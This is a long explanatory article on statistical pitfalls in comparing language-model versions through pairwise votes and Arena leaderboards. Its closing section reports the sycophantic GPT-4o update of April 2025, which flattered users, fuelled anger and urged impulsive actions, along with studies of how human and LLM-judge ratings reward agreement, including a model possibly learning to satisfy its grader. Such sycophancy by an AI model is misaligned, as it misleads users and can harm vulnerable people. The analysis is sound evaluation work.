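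Whether a win is statistically significant can depend on how the interval is computed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 20 pairs of short stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written which. GPT-5 won 60.0% of the 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the interval would run from about 52% to 68%, a clear win. GPT-5 also came out ahead in 99.9% of resamples of the story pairs. But a model that allowed for both raters and pairs gave an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%, so the win was no longer significant, and the 140 votes carried only about as much information as 32 independent ones.

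The raters mattered more because each cast 20 votes, while each pair received only seven, and because the raters' tastes differed so much. Across all the study's comparisons, which included two other models, one student chose the newer kind of model 80% of the time and another 36.7%. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same pair was only 0.030.

Some studies account for only one kind of clustering. *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents that turn videos into interactive worlds, collected 243 judgements from 12 raters and resampled the source videos but not the raters. Its intervals therefore apply only to those 12 raters, as the paper acknowledges. On Arena, Lee found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference, because visitors rarely submit the same prompt. That check doesn't account for multiple votes by the same visitor.

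When votes share both raters and prompts, the evaluator should use a statistical model that accounts for both, or at least report the wider of the two resampled intervals. Neither method works well with only a few raters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are fewer.

### No significant difference does not mean no regression

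After a test with no significant result, a developer may announce that the update caused no regression, which is probably the most common false reassurance in version comparisons. If the new version wins 46 of 100 votes, the difference is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from 36% to 56%, so the result is compatible with either a modest improvement or a serious loss.

Releasing every update unless a test shows harm also rewards poor testing, because a bad update is more likely to be released when the evaluator collects fewer votes. If the new version's true win rate is 45%, the evaluator will miss the regression about 11% of the time with 1,000 votes and about 83% of the time with 100.

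A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so the update fails unless the votes rule out an unacceptable loss. It has three steps.

1. Before collecting votes, choose the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the developer would tolerate a win rate just above 47%, but not 47% or less.
2. Collect the votes and calculate the 95% interval, allowing for clustering.
3. Pass the new version only if the whole interval is above 47%.

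| Votes | New version wins | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 47.8% to 52.2% | Pass |
| 400 | 204 (51%) | 46.1% to 55.9% | Fail |

The second version fails even though it won more than half its comparisons, because 400 votes can't rule out a win rate of 46.5%. It may well be the better version, and the developer can collect new votes to find out. With this rule, a version whose true win rate is 47% will pass only about 2.5% of the time.

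The first result might not hold if each rater cast several votes. If the 2,000 votes came from 100 raters with 20 votes each, and ρ is 0.05, the interval widens to 46.9–53.1% and the version fails. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for clustered data that also depends on whether the lower end of the interval is above the limit.

If two versions are equally good, an evaluator needs about 2,200 independent votes for an 80% chance of passing with a 47% limit. Ruling out a three-point loss therefore takes as many votes as detecting a three-point gain.

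Inconsistent raters make a non-inferiority test too lenient, because a version they really prefer only 45% of the time may appear at 47%. A developer who expects noisy votes should therefore set a stricter limit. The same noise makes it harder to show that a new version is an improvement.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that improved 31 categories and caused a loss in one that was a tenth larger than the limit. With 512 examples per category, a rule that released the update unless a test detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test let it through in 2.6%. A loss so close to the limit is very hard to detect, but the first rule would also miss larger losses if the test had few enough examples.

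A version can be measurably worse and still pass a non-inferiority test. If it wins 4,880 of 10,000 votes, the interval runs from 47.8% to 49.8%, which excludes both equality and the unacceptable loss. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models showed a statistically significant gap between the languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point limit the researchers had set, but this is reassuring only if that limit was sensible. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing for deterioration as well as non-inferiority, which guards against limits that are too generous.

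Small tolerated losses can also add up. If five updates in a row each have a true win rate of 47% against the previous version, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the fifth will win only about 35% of comparisons with the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference version, or setting a limit on the total loss.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators often check the result as votes arrive and stop once it is significant. Each extra check raises the risk of declaring a false winner. If two versions are equally good and the evaluator checks after every 100 votes up to 1,000, the probability of declaring a winner at some point is about 19% instead of the intended 5%.

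The simplest remedy is to fix the number of votes in advance and ignore the result until all the votes are in. The alternative is a test designed for repeated checking, such as the one based on imaginary bets in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026).

In a simple form of this test, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 on the new version. The stake grows by 10% when the new version wins a vote and shrinks by 10% when it loses. If the versions are equally good, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake will ever reach 40 is at most 1 in 40. The evaluator places a second stake on the old version under the same rules and stops when either stake reaches 40. The chance of a false winner stays below 5% no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

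If the true win rate is 55%, this takes about 740 votes on average, though individual tests vary widely. If it is 52%, bets of 10% are too large, and the stake will usually shrink even though the new version is better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore adjust the bet size to the win rate so far. They also choose prompts that are likely to produce a clear preference, and weight the votes to correct for that choice.

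Their method ranked several models with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. A developer comparing two versions of similar quality shouldn't expect the same saving, because much of it can come from settling easy comparisons quickly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that close models may need almost the full test. Their method also assumes that votes are independent once the prompt is known, so it doesn't correct for one person voting many times.

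*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) applies similar bets to test whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, which is the question a developer usually has to answer. An LLM judge first predicts the outcome on every prompt. People then check selected prompts, and their verdicts correct the estimate until the evidence is strong enough to stop. Zhou and colleagues show that checking only the prompts where the judge is unsure can slow the test down, because a confident judge can still be wrong and the bets have to stay small enough to withstand such errors.

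### Testing many categories

Dividing the results into categories also makes false findings more likely. If two versions are equally good in all 20 categories, and the evaluator tests each category at the 5% level with separate votes, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%. The evaluator might then report that the update made the model worse at poetry when it did not.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here means requiring 0.25% in each category. Detecting a true 55% win rate in one category then takes about 1,500 votes instead of 780. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. After a correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

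The developer doesn't need such a correction if it will release an update only when every category passes a non-inferiority test. A harmful update can get through only if the category it harms passes, which is unlikely however many other categories there are. However, good updates often fail. If an update has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten categories, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 4,400 votes per category, if the limit is 47% and the two versions are equally good.

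Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Every proposed update failed, even when further training had raised average accuracy, because each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples.

When a new version fails the test, the developer keeps the old one and needs fresh data for the next attempt, because retesting an adjusted model on the same examples gives it another chance to pass by luck. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an uncorrected test, at least one got through in 97.5% of trials.

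### How two votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes an evaluator would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its order. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion possible pairs. So they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two language models. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the Bradley–Terry model.

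The second fit shows whether the order changes, so every reported reversal is real. Because the search relies on estimates, it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order. The search takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

| Data | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
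| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes reversed the order of two successive GPT-4 previews, 1106 and 0125, at the top of the ranking. In each vote, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a vote has a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model gives its result a low probability. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified both votes as unlike a typical user's choice.

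On MT-bench, the 92 removals reversed the order of GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made this ranking more stable. Those may have helped, but they also found that rankings are harder to reverse when the scores are further apart. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 came from different companies, while the two previews were successive versions of one model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts or the questions helped.

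Removing the most influential votes is very different from measuring sampling error. A confidence interval shows how much the result would vary with a different random sample of votes, whereas Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove after seeing how people had voted. When they instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100.

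A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. If a new version wins 50.5% of direct comparisons, removing 1% of all the votes, chosen from its wins, erases its lead, whether there are 1,000 votes or 100,000. With 1,000 votes the lead could easily be luck, but with 100,000 it would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand tests.

The two GPT-4 previews were close in both senses. If randomly removing 1% of the votes changes the leader 23% of the time, the gap between the top two scores was probably less than a tenth of its standard error. Arena also publishes ranks in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Changing which models shared first place took the removal of 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

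The result is therefore a good reason to treat the two previews as tied on those votes. It doesn't show that they were equally good, that the two removed votes were mistakes, or that a handful of votes could reverse the ranking of two models with a wide gap between them. It also wouldn't justify deleting the two votes, because anyone who removes surprising votes after seeing which model they favour can choose the winner.

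## Reading leaderboard scores and choosing among many candidates

If there are no direct votes between two versions, an evaluator can subtract one public leaderboard score from the other and use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap into a predicted win rate. But the two scores may come from comparisons with different models, on different prompts and by different voters. The higher score may also be partly luck if that version was chosen from many candidates because it scored highest.

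### Comparing versions through other models

Leaderboard scores compare two versions indirectly, through the opponents they share. If the new version beats a third model 60% of the time and the old version beats it 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the new version would win about 55% of comparisons with the old one, even if the two have never been compared directly.

Comparing two versions through their scores against other models takes more votes than matching them directly. If all the models are about equally good and nobody declares a tie, 1,000 direct votes measure the gap between the two versions with a standard error of about 11 points. If each version instead gets 500 votes against other models whose scores are already known, both versions' scores contain errors, and the standard error of the gap doubles to about 22 points. Matching the precision of the direct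 test would take 4,000 votes in total. On a public leaderboard, visitors have already cast the votes, so needing more of them may not matter, but more votes won't fix a prediction that depends on a false assumption.

One such assumption is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Bradley–Terry model makes the stronger assumption that the first two win rates determine the third. The invented votes below follow an example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026).

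| Match | Votes |
|---|---|
| New version against old version | 55–45 |
| New version against third model | 55–45 |
| Old version against third model | 73–27 |

The new version wins both its matches, but the old version has 118 votes out of 200 and the new one has 110. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks models by the total votes they won, so it puts the old version about 19 points ahead. The leaderboard would show a regression even though people prefer the new version to the old one. This could happen if the old version is unusually good at whatever the third model does badly.

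On Arena, such inconsistencies seem to be real but small. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examined 15,001 votes that named a winner, covering 74 pairs of models, and found that even the best-fitting scores failed to reproduce 4.2% of the variation in head-to-head results. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this share averaged 2.5% by chance alone and reached 4.2% in fewer than one run in a hundred. The votes came from many people and many kinds of prompt, which may be enough to explain the excess.

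*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that leaderboard scores predict votes less accurately between versions of the same model. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decided comparisons, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Between dated versions of one model, votes were as one-sided as the Bradley–Terry model would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. This is probably because two versions share most of their habits, so voters judge them on the few differences. Voters also declared more ties between versions (44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models), so they tended either to see no difference or to agree on the winner.

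The 37% comes from only 17 pairs of versions. It falls to 19% if a tie counts as half a win, as Arena counts it. With ties counted this way, a 17-point gap would mean a win rate of 52.9% instead of 52.4%, which hardly matters. Correcting for the effect also didn't change the order of any two related models. The scores are therefore a better guide to which version people prefer than to how strongly they prefer it.

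Bakshi and colleagues also simulated how many votes it takes to measure the win rate between two versions. When the votes compared each version only with other models, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were. With about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly, the typical error was 3 points, and by the usual formula about 400 would reduce it to 2.5. With more direct votes than that, the estimate should be more accurate than one from any number of indirect votes.

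### Different dates, prompts and voters

The prompts that visitors submit to Arena change from year to year. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A version that collected most of its votes in 2023 was therefore scored on a different mix of prompts than its successor.

This would matter less if every model stayed on the site, but Arena retires old ones. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second kind became common, B's rating still reflected its early wins over D, with no later losses to D to offset them. Removing D completely changed the final ranking. Because the invented win rates are extreme, the simulation shows that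 retiring models can distort a ranking but doesn't show how often this happens.

Successive versions of a model are especially unlikely to be matched against each other. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena may retire a model because a newer one in the same series has been released, as with two dated releases of GPT-4o, the policy's example. The old version can therefore be removed just when people want to compare it with the new one.

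The source of the votes can change too. In March 2026 LMArena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two random models, and from 12 May it counted those votes. The requests in these sessions were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. LMArena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both biases. It also began adding votes from the previous two months, so some models' scores could change without any new votes.

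Sometimes a leaderboard entry keeps its name while the votes behind it change. On 12 July 2026, LMArena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, probably because Anthropic had relaunched the model with a new classifier that day. Someone who compared Fable 5's scores from June and late July would have been comparing two products and two sets of votes.

Anyone comparing two scores should at least take both from the same day's table. Only differences between scores matter, so Arena sets its scale by fixing the score of one reference model. In the data that Huang and colleagues studied, that model was Mixtral 8x7B, fixed at 1,114.

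Arena now lists a rank spread beside each model's rank. The spread runs from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given every model's confidence interval, and Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. This rule is cautious. If two scores each have a margin of ±10 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 20 points, but a gap of about 14 is already statistically significant if the errors are independent.

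### When to run a direct match

A public leaderboard is good enough when the gap between two versions is large. If the new version leads by 100 points, none of the problems above is likely to reverse the order. The leaderboard may also be the only evidence left if the developer has switched off the old version.

A direct comparison is worth running when the gap is small, when the two versions collected their votes in different periods, or when the customers' requests differ from those of Arena's visitors. The evaluator can give both versions the same prompts in the same week and show the responses to the same raters. LMSYS did something similar in 2023, when it put the March version of GPT-4 back online to compare it with its successor.

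### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Developers usually have several candidates for the next version, perhaps trained on different mixtures of data. Suppose that ten candidates are equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and that each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. If the developer picks the candidate with the highest measured score, that score will be about 1,215 on average, and the extra 15 points will be due to luck.

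The expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equal candidates | Average excess of the top score, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it describes the error in a single score that wasn't chosen for being high. The same thing happens with win rates. If a developer compares each of ten candidates with the old version, using 400 separate votes for each, and all eleven models are equally good, the highest-scoring candidate will win 53.8% of its votes on average. At least one candidate will show a statistically significant win about 22% of the time.

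Real candidates usually differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also finds a better model. Suppose the true scores of the ten candidates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The winner will score about 22 points above the average candidate, and about 11 of those points will be real. The developer was right to choose it, but advertising a 22-point lead would overstate how much better it is.

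Top scores on benchmarks with answer keys are inflated in the same way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the full number of tasks, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

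Xu and colleagues tested their correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Luck inflates the top score less when it affects all the candidates alike. If ten similar models answer the same questions, an easy set will raise all their scores and do little to separate the winner from the rest. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants could need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, shared luck probably reduces the inflation only slightly, since each variant collects its own votes on its own prompts.

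### Retesting the winner

To correct for this, the developer should pick the winner from the first set of votes, test it again on fresh ones, and publish only the second score. In the example with ten equal candidates, that score will average 1,200, because the luck that put the winner ahead doesn't carry over.

Pooling the two sets of votes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the winner's rating is 15 points too high after 1,200 votes, the pooled rating will still be about 8 points too high after 1,200 new votes and about 4 points too high after 3,600.

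The second test also needs new prompts and new answers from the old version. If the developer compared all ten candidates with the same stored answers, and those answers happened to be poor, every candidate would look like an improvement. Reusing those answers in the second test would repeat the mistake.

After a disappointing retest, a developer may be tempted to retest the runner-up, then the third candidate, until one does well, which again means choosing the best of several scores. The developer can avoid this by retesting two or three finalists together, choosing between them, and saving a final set of votes to measure the one it chose.

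### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) reports that some developers tested many private variants on Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. It counts 27 private variants from Meta, tested before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the variants by asking each model who had made it. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on Arena.

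To measure the advantage, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena they were the same. It also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests.

| Models | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
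| Aya-Vision-32B, different variants | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the stated error, so it is not a sign that Arena's scoring is faulty. If the stated errors are 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The gap still matters because a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained several places without improving the model. If the developer had presented the lower-scoring copy as the old version and the higher-scoring copy as the new one, the model would have appeared to improve by 17 points.

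The 38-point gap between the two 32B variants would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one more than the other. If so, private testing helped Cohere find the more popular variant, and the 1,097 score is probably also somewhat too high.

How much a developer gains from testing many variants is less clear. The May 2025 text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two results for its simulation, gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. They can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more variants should raise the top score. Singh and colleagues published another version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Its abstract gives neither figure and replaces Meta's name with "one provider", which tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second.

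In its reply, Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the gain. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than sampling error alone would produce after a few thousand votes. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That figure is believable. If all 50 variants were equally good and each had 3,000 votes, 30% of them ties, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 12 points on average. But 11 points is still more than the gap between many successive versions.

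Arena also said that any developer could test several variants, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is a fair defence of using votes to choose a model, but it doesn't justify reporting the winning score as if the developer had tested only one variant.

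### Llama 4 Maverick

New votes can't correct a score if they are for a different model from the one people can use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, and fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. When Arena tested the version people could download, it ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

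Meta had used the word "experimental", but many readers would still have taken the score as evidence about the model they could download. In the statement about Maverick that Willison quotes, Arena added that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but a fall from second to 32nd is very large. Adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental version down only three places, so those features probably don't explain most of the fall. The two versions may also have differed in tone or answer quality.

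### What Arena changed

After the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its broader policy of 30 April 2026, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes have arrived, but the policy gives no number. The policy also doesn't require Arena to discard the earlier votes, so some of the luck in them may remain in the final score.

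The policy also deals with the problem in the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many each developer could test, suggesting three at a time. Arena did neither. Its later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Readers therefore can't tell how many variants the developer of a new entry tested, and should wait for the preliminary mark to disappear before relying on a small lead.

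Other researchers have shown that people could also manipulate the rankings by working out which model wrote an answer and voting for or against it.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives developers Arena's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to ArenaHard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

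| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and contains no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the model became more useful, since a model can get better at writing emails without learning more chemistry.

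The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style requests without improving on a different kind of test. If the new version has trained on Arena's prompts and the old one hasn't, a higher Arena score may be weak evidence of how well it handles requests from the developer's own customers. The developer should compare the two on customer requests that neither version saw in training.

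## When users prefer the worse version

A new version can win a fair comparison, with plenty of votes from the right people, and still be worse by its developer's standard. More votes won't fix this if the raters share a preference for something the developer has decided answers shouldn't do. The best-documented case is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, a sycophantic model got through every stage of OpenAI's review.

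### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

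An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, then

lead of the frank answer = (1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

With a weight of 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. With 40%, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery.

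*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose between versions of ChatGPT, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it.

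| Stage of review | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
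| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices, usage | Users seemed to like it |

Accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. The company chose to rely on good figures over a few people's impressions.

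OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

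The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A rule that HH must be no more sycophantic than GG would therefore have allowed HH to flatter people too much.

Most users may still have preferred HH despite the complaints. People who complain are a biased sample, and OpenAI's account gives no figures from the A/B test. OpenAI withdrew HH because the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it would have been unacceptable even if users had kept preferring HH.

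### Training and approving with the same feedback

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. It then used an A/B test that measured the same kind of approval to pick HH from the finalists and justify launching it, so the test couldn't show what went wrong.

Suppose one candidate gives better advice, which raises its share of thumbs up by 1 point. Another gives worse advice, which lowers its share by 1 point, but it also flatters people, which raises the share by 3. Training on these ratings will favour the flattering candidate, and so will an A/B test with a million new users who have the same taste for flattery.

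Training a model on user ratings also makes those ratings less informative. Before training, a higher share of thumbs up may be a reasonable sign of better help. Afterwards, the model has learned whatever earns a thumbs up, and the developer can't tell from the ratings how much of that is help and how much is flattery. The developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or later outcomes in users' lives.

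Replacing users with an LLM judge can lead to the same problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a judge rewarded a small Llama model for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with instructions that stressed one of these qualities agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played it down. The researchers, at Meta, had picked qualities likely to cause this, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often.

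Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to affect the average. Some of them might give a thumbs up to an answer that reinforced a delusion.

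### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and to try some updates with volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

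The next major model was much less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the training signal and the test results, the model may have learned partly to satisfy the grader, which would repeat the April problem with a better measure. The results from real traffic are more reassuring, since users wrote those requests for their own purposes. But they show only that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy once it had identified the fault and had a score for it, which it lacked in April.

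Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes Michelle Pokras, an OpenAI research lead, who wrote in May 2026 that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant was less sycophantic. The system card for the models that replaced it in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has sections on mental health and factual errors but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still have tested for sycophancy, but readers can't use the card to compare the new models with the old one on it.

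The August release also tested the promise to let a bad result block a launch. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its online tests had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

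This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025. OpenAI was now counting bad answers in real use instead of asking whether people liked them, and simulated conversations built around past failures exaggerate how often a model fails. But finding no increase in a rare harm can be weak evidence. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer, a test needs about 780,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The card gives no figures for the online tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large enough.

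### How much people like sycophantic answers

Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

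In another test, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each pair of answers, five crowd workers chose between one that corrected the user and one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers couldn't look anything up and were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so their errors are better evidence that persuasive falsehoods are hard to spot than that people want approval.

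A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated votes by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used an LLM to grade how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human choices. On 299 test items, the LLM's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

| Source of the votes | How often the more agreeable answer won | Lead on valid factual claims (points) | Lead on invalid moral claims (points) |
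|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers | 58.8% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena, visitors | 58.9% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 52.5% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

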